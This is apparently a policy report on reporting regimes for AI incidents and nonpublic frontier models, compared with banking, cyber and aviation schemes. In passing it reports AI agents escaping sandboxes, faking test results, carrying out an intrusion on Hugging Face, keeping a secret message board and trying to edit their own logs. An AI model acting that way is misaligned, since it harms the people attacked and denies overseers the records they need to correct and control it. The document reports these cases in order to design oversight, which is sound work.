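Banks have a strong incentive to report too much. A bank that fails to report a money launderer can face a huge fine. FinCEN imposed over $1.3 billion in civil penalties in fiscal 2025, almost all on TD Bank. A bank that reports an innocent customer normally faces no penalty, and the law protects it if the customer sues. This imbalance leads to "defensive filing," in which a bank reports a transaction mainly to protect itself.

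### How higher fines can produce less information

*A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2006) presents a formal model of defensive filing. A bank checks transactions and decides which to report, and the government then decides how hard to investigate. The bank is never certain whether a transaction is criminal. The government sees only whether the bank filed a report, not how suspicious the bank was. It fines the bank only if it proves that an unreported transaction was money laundering.

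In a hypothetical example, a bank handles 1,000 transfers, of which 100 are money laundering. Its staff judge 90 percent of each kind correctly, so they suspect 90 of the criminal transfers and 90 of the 900 honest ones.

The bank reports only transfers that look suspicious, so the government receives 180 reports, half of which are correct. Of the 820 unreported transfers, 10 are criminal, or one in 82.

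In the model, the government's best investigation effort for a transfer is *qV*/2*k*, where *q* is the probability that the transfer is criminal, *V* is the value to society of prosecuting it, and *k* determines how fast costs rise with effort. Reported transfers are much more likely to be criminal than unreported ones, so the government puts much more effort into investigating them. If it discovers the truth about 82 percent of reported transfers and 2 percent of unreported ones, which fits the formula, it prosecutes about 74 of the 100 launderers.

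A transfer that looks clean to the bank has a one-in-82 chance of being criminal and, if it is, a one-in-50 chance of being discovered. The chance of a fine is therefore one in 4,100. If a report costs the bank $100 to prepare, reporting the transfer makes financial sense once the fine exceeds $410,000.

When the fine rises above $410,000, the bank reports all 1,000 transfers. The reports no longer help the government distinguish suspicious transfers from clean ones, so it spreads its effort evenly. By the same formula, it discovers the truth about 16 percent of the transfers and prosecutes 16 launderers, the same number it would have caught with no reports.

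Fines can also be too low. If checking a transfer costs the bank $20, any fine below about $21,000 makes it cheaper to skip the checks and risk being caught. If the fine is between $21,000 and $410,000, the bank checks every transfer and reports only the suspicious ones. So as fines rise from zero, prosecutions first increase and then fall.

In Takáts's model, the government investigates more harmful crimes harder, so it is more likely to catch a bank that didn't report one. This raises the bank's expected penalty for a fine of any given size, so Takáts argues that fines should be lower for more harmful crimes. He also suggests a period without fines for banks that report well, and a fee for each report, so that banks would have a reason to leave out weak ones.

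### Is defensive filing as bad as the model predicts?

American data up to 2004 fit the model. FinCEN's fines for failing to report rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. The number of reports banks filed grew by about 20,000 a year in the late 1990s and by about 45,000 a year after 2001, yet money laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999. FinCEN complained that institutions were reporting transactions whether or not they were suspicious. But prosecutions can fall for many reasons, including a change of priorities after the attacks of September 11, 2001, so these data are suggestive at best.

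A more careful test from Italy suggests that banks don't file extra reports only to protect themselves. *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared banks that the authorities inspected in 2012 and 2013 with banks they didn't. Inspections led banks to file more reports, particularly when the authorities followed up with a reprimand, a fine or some other action. The number of high-quality reports also rose. If the banks had only been protecting themselves, most of the extra reports should have been poor ones.

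The two findings are compatible. In Takáts's model, more pressure improves reporting until fines become excessive, and Italian banks may not have reached that point. An inspector can also ask why a bank missed a particular case, which is more useful feedback than a large fine years later. Gara and colleagues cite Brigitte Unger and Frans van Waarden's comparison of the US and the Netherlands, which both gave banks more discretion over what to report. Reports became more informative in the Netherlands, where the authorities relied more on educating banks, but only more numerous in the US, where the authorities relied more on harsh penalties.

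The model's most doubtful assumption today is that the government learns only "suspicious" or "not suspicious" from a report. Real reports include names, amounts and a written explanation, and investigators can search them. In fiscal 2025, government agencies searched FinCEN's data almost 64 million times. A useless report does much less harm if it sits in a database until somebody searches for a name in it.

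| Criminal tax investigations opened in fiscal 2025 | Share |
|---|---|
| Main suspect had at least one report of some kind on file | 88.6% |
| Investigation began because of a report | 11.7% |

These FinCEN figures show that the reports are mostly useful as an archive. Investigators usually find a suspect some other way and then look up what the banks have filed. The reports also reveal patterns. For example, a FinCEN analysis that Orrick (2026) summarizes found that money-transfer companies often suspected human smuggling because they could not verify a relationship between sender and recipient.

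But an archive gives early warning only if somebody reads the reports as they come in. If an AI agency opened a report about a broken sandbox only after the model had attacked a hospital, the report might help prosecutors, but it would be too late to protect the hospital. Excess reports are therefore a bigger problem for pre-harm reporting than for criminal investigation.

In April 2026, FinCEN proposed letting banks concentrate their compliance work on higher-risk activity (FinCEN, 2026). The change is meant to produce more useful information while keeping suspicion as the trigger for reporting.

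### Cyberattacks on critical infrastructure

The US Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in 2022 and told the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to work out the details, but the law's main duties have not taken effect. Covered organizations, including thousands of companies, will have 72 hours to report a cyberattack once they reasonably believe it has happened, and 24 hours to report a ransom payment.

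CISA's 2024 proposal would cover an attack that had one of four results:

- a substantial loss of the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a computer system;
- a serious impact on the safety of operations;
- a disruption of the organization's business;
- unauthorized access through a cloud provider, another supplier or a compromised product.

This threshold is lower than death or injury, but it doesn't cover near misses. An organization doesn't have to report an attack that it blocks before any of these results occur.

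PwC's *Cyber reporting for critical infrastructure* (2026) gives CISA's estimate that the proposed rule would affect 316,244 organizations. CISA expected about 210,000 reports by 2033 and a total cost of $2.6 billion, including $1.4 billion for industry. The largest expected cost to industry was reading and understanding the rule, which more than 300,000 organizations would have to do whether or not anyone attacked them. That cost would be tiny under a frontier AI law that covered half a dozen developers.

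CISA missed its October 2025 deadline to finish the rule. Many commenters wanted it to cover fewer organizations and events and to match other federal reporting rules more closely. *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, 2026) reports that CISA held town halls on the rule in June, after a funding lapse postponed those planned for spring. CISA sent a final version to the White House on October 1, 2026. *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*, by the law firm Wiley, notes that the text was not yet public, so nobody outside government knew how far CISA had narrowed the rule.

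The CIRCIA rule was still awaiting approval on November 10 (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*). Until it takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report to CISA, and reporting is voluntary for everyone else.

### What the trigger explains and what it doesn't

| Scheme | Trigger | Reports | Main incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA's aviation system | Anything a worker thinks was unsafe | Over 100,000 a year | Limited immunity for reporting |
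| Medical devices | Death, serious injury, or a malfunction likely to cause one if it recurs | About 1.3 million a year, 2019 to 2022 | Penalties for not reporting |
| Automated driving | A crash soon after the system was on | 522 in the first ten months | Penalties for not reporting |
| Suspicious financial activity | Knowledge or suspicion of crime | 4.8 million in fiscal 2025 | Large penalties for not reporting |
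| CIRCIA, as proposed | A cyberattack with substantial effects | About 210,000 expected by 2033 | Not yet in force |

The trigger mostly determines what kind of event gets reported and how easily companies can dispute whether an event qualifies. Companies can usually agree on whether an airbag went off, but not always on whether a transaction was suspicious or whether a malfunction would be likely to injure someone if it happened again. A low trigger also guarantees that most reports will describe events that hurt nobody. Near-miss rules are meant to collect such events, so a high share of them doesn't show that the threshold is too low.

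The number of reports depends on the number of filers, the amount of activity and the threat of penalties, as well as on the reporting threshold. NASA's aviation reporting system has no lower limit, yet it receives about a fiftieth as many reports as the banking system. Italy's banks filed more reports after inspections although the legal threshold had not changed, so enforcement accounts for at least part of what looks like a threshold's effect.

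Immunity and penalties affect who reports, how candidly they report, and who should receive the reports. Wei and Heim found that industries rarely use one system both to learn from mistakes and to punish them, because people are reluctant to report voluntarily to an agency that can fine them. They suggest that AI might need a separate system for each purpose. Any safe harbor for AI developers would have to address the same conflict.

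Feedback to people who file reports is probably underrated. NASA publishes a monthly newsletter of report excerpts, which is read about 1.5 million times a year and shows pilots that somebody uses what they send. Gara and colleagues cite a Malaysian study which found that giving banks evidence that the reporting system worked could improve their compliance. These examples don't prove that feedback increases reporting in general, but it costs so little that an AI agency should provide it anyway.

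The number of reports these schemes receive is not a good measure of safety. Reports to NASA fell from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, mainly because the pandemic had grounded so many planes. When reports to an aviation foundation's program fell in 2025, the foundation warned that the drop might only mean employees were taking part less, according to AIN (2025).

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, explain that a raw count of incident reports depends on how willing people are to report, how much they use the technology, and how often that use causes harm. They propose estimating use and harm separately and comparing the trends. If use doubles and harm rises by half, harm per use has fallen by a quarter, even though more people are getting hurt.

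Their example of chatbots encouraging self-harm shows how unstable counts of AI incidents can be. In the AI Incident Database, they found two matching cases in 2024 and entries representing between 10,014 and 110,025 cases in 2025. Six of the 2025 entries were about individual people, and three were broad accounts of a wider problem, one of them based on a statement by OpenAI. One company's disclosure can therefore change the apparent size of a problem far more than any real change in the technology.

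### How AI differs

Six or seven frontier developers would send far fewer reports than banks do. If each sent 100 a year, the total would be 600 or 700, fewer than NASA received in two average working days in 2023. A small team of specialists could read every report and phone the company about it. A law that covers only frontier developers is therefore unlikely to overwhelm the agency. The risk would be much greater if companies could comply by sending every odd transcript that an automated monitor flags, or if the law also covered the thousands of businesses that use AI agents.

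The small number of companies also makes NASA's confidentiality hard to copy, because competitors could often guess who had filed an anonymous report. The immunity is an imperfect fit too, because NASA's program protects individuals who fear for their careers. An engineer who noticed a sandbox escape might be in much the same position as a pilot, but the AI laws put the reporting duty on companies, which fear lawsuits, bad publicity and helping their competitors.

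AI models also change quickly, so a report about one model's tendency to fake test results may be obsolete in six months. A report about an incorrect aviation chart stays useful until someone corrects the chart. Reports about the systems around a model should stay useful longer than reports about its behavior, because the next model may use the same sandbox, passwords and monitoring. An AI agency would probably learn more if it asked about failed controls as well as model behavior on its reporting form.

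A more serious difference is that AI incidents are easier to hide. A road crash leaves damaged cars, witnesses and often a police report, so NHTSA has some chance of discovering one that a company didn't report. When a model misbehaves in an internal test, the only evidence may be in the company's logs. In Takáts's model, a fine influences the bank only to the extent that the government might discover the unreported crime. With almost no chance of discovery, even a $1 million fine gives an AI company little reason to report. For now, underreporting seems a much more likely problem than overreporting, and inspections or whistleblower protections might do more to reduce it than higher fines.

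There is also no standard way to describe or count AI incidents. Mascellino reports that CISA's new form for cyberattacks uses a widely known framework for describing what attackers do, which should help the agency notice when separate reports belong to the same campaign. AI companies have no equally established vocabulary for a model that evades monitoring or escapes a sandbox, and it isn't clear what counts as one event. A company could report an attack like the one on Hugging Face as one incident, as several at different stages, or as hundreds (one for each agent), and its yearly total would change accordingly.

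## June to December 2026: proposals to show governments nonpublic models

Even under a very low reporting threshold, a company files an incident report only after something has happened, so a government that wants to learn what the next model can do has to ask about the model itself. Between June and December 2026, the White House, a think tank close to it and the head of Anthropic each proposed ways of asking about nonpublic models, which the public can't use because they are in training, used only internally or restricted to selected partners.

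### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026, about sixteen months after revoking Biden's order and the reporting duty in it. The new order is mainly about hacking. Its text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. The NSA's director decides which models are good enough at it to count as "covered frontier models." The agencies also had to design a framework under which a developer can:

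- ask the government whether a model still under development is covered;
- give officials access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners," such as companies that run critical infrastructure;
- choose those partners together with the government.

The order's testing period of up to 30 days comes before even a restricted release, which is better than a deadline tied to a public launch. If the order had been in force and Anthropic had taken part, officials could have started testing Claude Mythos Preview on March 8, twelve days after Anthropic's staff got it and 30 days before the first partners did. They could have used that time for defense through the clearinghouse the order creates to find software flaws and distribute patches. A model that finds new flaws helps defenders most before attackers have anything similar. But the order sets no minimum,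 so a company could offer two days and still count as taking part.

Trump's order lets officials examine a model itself, but only if the developer agrees. Examining a model is much more informative than reading the reports about large models that Biden's order required. Trump's order doesn't authorize any licensing or permit requirement, so officials who found something alarming would have to persuade the company to delay release or use some other legal power.

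A draft from May would have allowed up to 90 days for testing, but some industry officials wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The law firm Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes the order as voluntary in form but stresses how much government machinery it creates. TechTarget adds that the order may not be voluntary in practice for companies that want federal contracts.

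According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for legislators, the framework could miss a dangerous model if major developers decline to join, the criteria for covered models are too narrow, or the review is too short to find the problem. The order also provides no new money, and the Treasury had not specifically requested any for the clearinghouse.

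The benchmarks measure only hacking, so the criteria are narrow by design. The criteria don't cover a model that could help someone make a pathogen, or one that deceives its developer, unless it is also good at hacking.

OpenAI's blueprint, published the same day as the order, went further by proposing mandatory evaluation before release by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests AI models. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that under this plan CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could release its model if CAISI missed its deadline. An understaffed CAISI would therefore have little effect. Eight days after OpenAI's blueprint, Anthropic proposed a testing regime in which the government could block or reverse the deployment of a model that failed.

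### The undisclosed-models loophole

The America First Policy Institute's *Under the Radar* praises the order but argues that it misses the best models. The institute, founded by officials from Trump's first administration, is concerned with "undisclosed models," which are fully trained but known to and used by only the company's staff. It estimates that in early 2026 these were about two months ahead of the best public models. The order's 30-day period is counted back from a planned release to partners, so it never starts for a model that the company plans to keep to itself. A developer can ask officials about a model under development, but it isn't clear whether or when the officials would then get to test it.

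The same gap appeared in a mandatory rule later in June. On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving foreigners access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, after reportedly learning that users could get around the safeguards on the models' hacking ability. Anthropic withdrew both models from all users. Commerce partly lifted the controls on June 26 and removed them from Fable 5 on June 30. A reportedly leaked copy of Lutnick's letter named only Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and some reports suggest that a successor to Mythos finished training in late June without facing controls. If so, Anthropic's foreign staff might have been free to use a better model than the one the government had just barred them from using.

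The America First Policy Institute also mentions Safe Superintelligence, a company run by OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever. Safe Superintelligence has never released a model, so the government cannot see what the company has built.

The institute's best argument is that a foreign government could steal an undisclosed model and attack American networks with a better hacking tool than the networks' defenders had. Its argument about disloyal employees is weaker because it relies on estimates of how many researchers are foreign nationals, which don't measure how many would misuse a model.

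It proposes three remedies:

1. The agencies could interpret the existing voluntary framework to include undisclosed models.
2. The president could require top companies to give several agencies access to such models.
3. The president could require, or invite, regular reports on what the companies' best undisclosed models can do, perhaps every month.

The first remedy could start quickly, but it would close the loophole only for companies that chose to take part. The second would bind every company, but the proposal doesn't name a statute that would allow it. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act to demand information, and a demand for access to the model would be more likely to be challenged in court. The third remedy, reports, would give officials less information than access would, but it is the easiest to start, and officials could use the reports to decide which models to test.

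Under all three remedies, a company would have to disclose any system, at any stage of development, that matched or beat the company's previous best result on the classified benchmarks. This would stop a company from avoiding the rule by calling a model unfinished. But models improve in small steps during training, so a company might beat its own record several times in a month and would have to keep testing to know. The rule would be more workable if it applied only to improvements above a minimum size.

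### Reports, notices and access

The simplest design is a report on a fixed schedule. The America First Policy Institute suggests including benchmark scores, the computing power a company devotes to undisclosed models, and weaknesses in the models and the infrastructure around them. That is much more specific than the summaries of a company's own assessments that SB 53 requires. If a new result is equally likely to come on any day, officials would wait about two weeks for it on average with monthly reports, compared with six or seven weeks with quarterly ones. At least one monthly report would have been due during the six weeks Anthropic had Mythos Preview internally before announcing it.

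A company could still schedule an important test for the day after a deadline, or test in a way that produces low scores. In July, OpenAI switched off its safety filters to measure its models' full hacking ability. A company that left its filters on could truthfully report a lower score. Companies should therefore have to state on the reporting form how they ran each test.

A notice tied to the start of training, like the EU's, reaches the government earliest but contains little about what the model can do. The company sends it once per model, or updates it if plans change. A company could avoid sending one by continuing to train an old model and claiming that it had never started a new one. A rule that also counts later training, as SB 53 does, makes this harder.

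A company can avoid a capability notice by not running the test. The second remedy above would partly fix this by also covering models "likely to become covered if tested." A company would then have trouble defending a decision to skip a hacking test on a model with excellent coding scores.

Access to a nonpublic model lets officials run their own tests instead of trusting the company's summary. A company could mislead them by providing a weaker version than the one its staff use, or one with its safeguards on. To guard against this, officials could ask for the version the company uses most internally and check the usage records. Testing would also take more experts and computing power than reading a report, and officials would need enough of both to learn something in the time allowed.

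A more radical proposal would also give researchers at rival companies access to a model once the developer's own staff started using it. A company would then gain less of an advantage from automating AI research, because its rivals would get the resulting tools too, and their safety teams could find faults that the developer had missed. But the developer could charge rivals an absurdly high price or give them a degraded copy. The plan would probably also speed up AI progress at first by helping companies that had fallen behind.

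### Evaluators inside the companies

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei argued that AI companies should slow the improvement of their models so that safety work could keep up. His plan included having each company host outside evaluators with roughly an employee's access. Anthropic committed to this unilaterally and has since begun working with such evaluators.

On September 29, six AI companies signed a voluntary White House accord on "super intelligence." *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. Such audits inform a government only if someone is required to share the results with it. Amodei considers the accord a call for steps similar to his own. Basu (2026) was less impressed, summarizing the terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating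 ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering giving the accord legal force.

Embedded evaluators can notice things that nobody thought to ask about, which is a big advantage over any kind of report. They can also compare what a company writes with what its staff say. But a company could move sensitive work to a team the evaluators don't see, answer their questions slowly, or limit what they may repeat outside. Evaluators who want to be invited back also have a reason to soften their criticism.

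| Design | What it discloses | To whom | How often | Easiest way to evade it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar report | Test scores, internal computing use, known weaknesses | One or more agencies | Monthly or quarterly | Test lightly, or just after the deadline |
| Notice at start of training | That a large model is coming | An agency | Once per model, with updates | Keep training an old model |
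| Capability notice | That a model can do something dangerous | An agency | At each new threshold | Don't run the test |
| Access for officials | The model itself | Agencies that can test it | Each new covered model | Hand over a weaker version |
| Access for rivals | The model itself | Competing developers | Continuously | Charge too much, or degrade the copy |
| Embedded evaluators | Whatever they can see | The evaluators, then whoever the agreement allows | Continuously | Hide projects, or redact the findings |

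OpenAI's internal model, which carried out most of the Hugging Face intrusion, is a difficult case for these designs. OpenAI never meant to release it, so the 30-day period in Trump's order would never have started. If the model was large enough to require a notice at the start of training, officials would have known by May that it existed. A monthly report might have included its high hacking scores but not the agents' secret message board, unless the form had a question about misconduct. An embedded evaluator would have had the best chance of learning about the warning signs in late May, though even the OpenAI staff who handled July's outage hadn't heard about them.

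### Amodei's outline for a law

On November 30, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out five principles for federal legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing the frontier more generally. Several would apply before release. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes the main proposals and responds to them for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

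A company would have to assess the risks whenever it started training a new frontier model or began using one internally. It would also have to publicly disclose serious incidents involving the model. Government agencies, or outside organizations they license, would test frontier models. All frontier companies would have to host embedded evaluators, who would check whether the companies' safety practices were adequate and worked as described.

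An assessment at the start of training can describe security and plans but not what the finished model does. An assessment at internal deployment can include test results, so it matters more for early warning. Neither would help a government unless the company had to file it, and a useful law would set a filing deadline.

Amodei would also make companies wait before using a much more capable model to improve future ones. He suggests 60 to 90 days at first, which an agency could extend considerably. The wait is meant to stop AI systems from building their own successors without human understanding, but it would also give outsiders time to examine a model before it helps build the next one. A company could try to avoid the wait by upgrading its model in small steps, none of which would count as "significantly" more capable.

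Lifland supports the assessments, testing and evaluators but considers the wait too short. He estimates, with wide uncertainty, that even applying it to every small improvement from January 2027 would delay AI that fully automates AI research by only about two months. Anthropic has promised to try a 14-day wait itself. In Lifland's model, continuing that wait throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the same milestone by about two weeks.

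The government could also block any release, internal training or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk, following a defined administrative process. Amodei hopes this process would prevent arbitrary, secret decisions. Lifland replies that disputed judgments are unavoidable while the science of assessing AI risk is immature, but he would still rather the government made them than the companies.

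The outline differs from the FRONTIER Act on state law. Amodei wants federal rules to be mainly a minimum that states could exceed in most areas, and he doesn't want compliance to protect a company from being sued. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agrees with both points. Under Amodei's approach, a state could keep a lower reporting threshold than Congress chose. But companies might report less candidly if a victim's lawyers could later use the reports in court.

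So far the outline has little support in Washington. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that people outside Anthropic have responded coolly to Amodei's proposals.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Anthropic had already let outsiders study how much its internal models were speeding up its own research, one of the most sensitive questions about those models. METR, the nonprofit that had helped study OpenAI's agents, sent the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff from August 12 to October 29. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

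METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. It guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. No transparency law required Anthropic to produce such an estimate, and an official would have found it very hard to make one from public documents.

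Readers have to take much of this on trust because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." METR had kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether the findings depended on it. METR could also share its overall conclusions about risk freely, and it published a table describing the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

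The redactions matter because much of the evidence was ambiguous. METR found several plausible interpretations of it, and researchers at both organizations were unsure how to combine them. Other experts might have found a better interpretation if they had seen the data.

The access also showed that Anthropic's public wording, though not false, sounded much more certain than its private wording. In August, Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the same report put the central estimate just below 2 and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

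METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low. But METR thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. On November 10, five days after METR published, Anthropic disclosed in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and the progress it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones.

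In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a weak staff survey. Anthropic still gave METR more access afterward, which is fairly good evidence that evaluators can stay independent without payment or legal powers. But a company that expected bad findings could choose not to invite evaluators, and officials learn nothing about other companies when one volunteers access.

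Anthropic's reason for the redactions makes sense for a document that competitors will read, but it doesn't apply to a government agency, which doesn't compete with Anthropic. In its review of OpenAI's blueprint, the Institute for Security and Technology recommended filing an unredacted copy with a regulator and having someone settle disputes over redactions. If a law had required this, Anthropic could have published the same report while officials read the evidence behind it.

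### Weaknesses in cryptography

On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026) said they had told the US government first. They did not name the affected algorithms and are withholding their methods. They saw no immediate threat to the public and no effect on the newer US standards designed to resist quantum computers, but both now plan to switch to those standards earlier, in the first half of 2027.

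The government had acted on the information before the public knew its source. On December 2, the NSA urged the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" the same switch, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...*, published that month by the cybersecurity news site The Record. The US had also briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency, which confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, and that it concerned algorithms in current use.

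This disclosure worked the way pre-harm information is supposed to. Nobody had been hurt, the companies kept the dangerous details out of public view, and officials could start protecting networks. The disclosure also covered a kind of capability that Trump's order leaves out if a company has no plans to release the model. California's law would not have required an incident report, but Moran's bill probably would have, because of its capability triggers.

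It was also an unusually easy case for voluntary disclosure, because the discovery was impressive and didn't embarrass either company. Both also depend on secure networks and could not move everyone else to new standards alone. OpenAI had much less reason to volunteer the warning signs it noticed in May, and no government is known to have heard about them until after the Hugging Face intrusion.

The companies disclosed a weakness their models had found rather than what the models can do, so officials could prepare for that weakness without knowing whether the same models would soon find another. The government's head start could also be short, because two companies found weaknesses separately and a third, perhaps in another country, may be able to do the same.

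### Leaks, theft and what governments do with early knowledge

Companies worry most about leaks to competitors, who would value a description of training methods far more than a test score. Officials mostly don't need the methods. To prepare for a model that can break into hospital networks, for example, they need to know how well it hacks and when others may have something similar. Trump's order also makes access subject to confidentiality, intellectual-property and nondisclosure rules. Trade secrets are hardest to protect when officials want evidence about research acceleration, because that evidence is closely tied to how a company trains its models. METR's experience suggests that evaluators can study such evidence on site and publish their conclusions without most of the data.

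Theft is a more serious problem. The Congressional Research Service warns that federal systems holding sensitive details of many companies' models could attract attackers. Officials can reduce this danger by testing models on the developer's own computers, so the weights never leave them. The monthly reports proposed by the America First Policy Institute would include weaknesses in models and infrastructure, but a file of unrepaired weaknesses at every leading developer would be very valuable to a foreign spy. Companies should repair most of these weaknesses first and report only those that need outside help.

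Disclosure might also make companies race harder. If officials learned that one developer was far ahead, they might encourage others to catch up, and a leak could prompt a foreign government to spend more. But companies already race without knowing exactly where their rivals stand, and fear may lead them to overestimate a competitor. Officials who heard from every developer could better judge whether a claimed emergency was real. On international competition, Amodei welcomes a hotline between the United States and China for reporting AI incidents.

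The last objection is that the government could misuse the information. The NSA spies on foreign networks as well as defending American ones, so it might prefer to exploit a weakness quietly for a while. Officials also help choose the trusted partners under Trump's order and could favor companies they like. Some could trade on what they learn. Bitcoin's price fell sharply around the cryptography announcement, according to Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048...* (December 2026), and anyone who had heard about the weaknesses earlier could have bet on the fall. Keeping the government uninformed would leave the same opportunities to company employees, who answer to fewer people. It would be better to give the information to more than one agency and to limit by law what each may do with it.

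Companies also have to consider what officials might do to them. In June, Lutnick's controls applied to two models the government knew about and, reportedly, not to the successor that had just finished training. However he learned of the weak safeguards, other companies could see that Anthropic had lost the use of its best public models because of them, while its unreleased model was not restricted.

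## Late 2026: what the receiving agencies would need

An early report helps only if someone at the receiving office can understand it, judge how urgent it is and get the problem fixed. In California that office is a cybersecurity center with many other duties. In New York it is a new unit that announced its first full-time hire in September 2026 and must start receiving incident reports on January 1, 2027.

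### The offices that exist

California's reports go through a portal run by the Cybersecurity Integration Center at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). The center also sponsors free membership in a cyber-threat sharing network for the state's public bodies. Its first annual summary of AI incidents is due from January 1, 2027. The summary could be very short, since Cal OES wouldn't tell legislators in August whether it had received any reports.

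The state has to compete with AI companies for the few people who know this subject. For example, since working on *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer, Ziosi and others on carrying out SB 53, one contributor has moved to Cal OES, one to Anthropic and one to OpenAI. Ganz and Koch, in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, wrote that AI expertise in California's government "barely exists", though the attorney general's office had announced it was hiring an expert.

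New York's unit, DIGIT (Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust), is part of the state's Department of Financial Services. Its first full-time hire was Marc Gilman, former head of compliance at an AI security company, who became deputy director, as Spangler reported on September 21 in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026). DIGIT's registration portal opened on November 10, and large developers must register by January 1. A week after the portal opened, the attorney general announced a separate unit to enforce the RAISE Act and was still hiring for it, according to *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (EconoTimes, 2026).

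| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Registration of developers | None under SB 53 | Large developers, by January 1, 2027 |
| Dedicated funding | None under SB 53 | Fees charged to large developers |
| Incident deadline | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Express power to send internal-use summaries to other governments | No | Yes |
| First annual report | From January 1, 2027 | From January 1, 2028 |

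New York's design is better. DIGIT will have a list of the large companies it covers, while the Carnegie report still lists which companies California should cover as an open question. According to Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*, DIGIT can also issue regulations and guidance, so it could settle some of the details below without new legislation. But it has had very little time to hire people who can use these powers.

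### Keeping the evidence

GovAI's September brief recommends that the law specify which data developers must preserve. The reporting provisions in California and New York don't require companies to keep any logs. In the EU, companies that sign the Code of Practice promise to keep records relevant to serious incidents for at least five years.

OpenAI's staff unknowingly erased the agents' message board in July when they repaired the system it was on. A preservation rule would therefore have to apply before the repair, so that engineers copied the affected system first and fixed it afterwards. At a minimum, the company should keep:

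- the exact version of the model and its settings, including any safeguards that were switched off;
- everything the agent wrote, including its reasoning, and every command it ran;
- its network connections and the login credentials it used;
- any warnings from staff or monitoring software, and what people did about them.

The warnings are the part of the record a company is most likely to leave out, because they are embarrassing and often exist only in chat messages. They would also have been the most useful part at OpenAI.

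The agents must not be able to change the logs. OpenAI's agents tried to edit theirs, so each record should go immediately to a separate system that accepts new entries but no changes. A year seems a sensible minimum for keeping the logs, because the hijacking of a German website in May became public only in September.

Keeping every log is expensive, and logs of public products contain customers' private conversations. A rule could avoid most of the privacy problem by at first covering only logs from tests and internal use, where most of the known intrusions began.

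### Tracing an agent to its developer

GovAI also wants more reliable "agent attribution," meaning a way to tell which agent did something and who is responsible for it. Hugging Face could reconstruct what its attacker had done but could not tell whose model it was, and OpenAI took more than a week to work that out.

Agents could attach a digital signature to their requests to prove their identity, as websites do. This would work for an agent shopping on a customer's behalf, but an agent that has escaped from a sandbox has no reason to sign its requests. For test environments, developers would do better to send all outgoing traffic through a few gateways whose internet addresses they have registered with an agency. A victim could then look up the address. An agent that found a route around the gateways would still be hard to trace.

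An agency could also have every frontier developer search its records for signs of the attack. The victim would provide the times, addresses and commands from its own logs, and each developer would have two days to check them and reply. With about half a dozen developers, existing technology would be enough, provided they keep good logs and are required to answer. Such a search might have identified OpenAI's agents while Hugging Face was still cleaning up.

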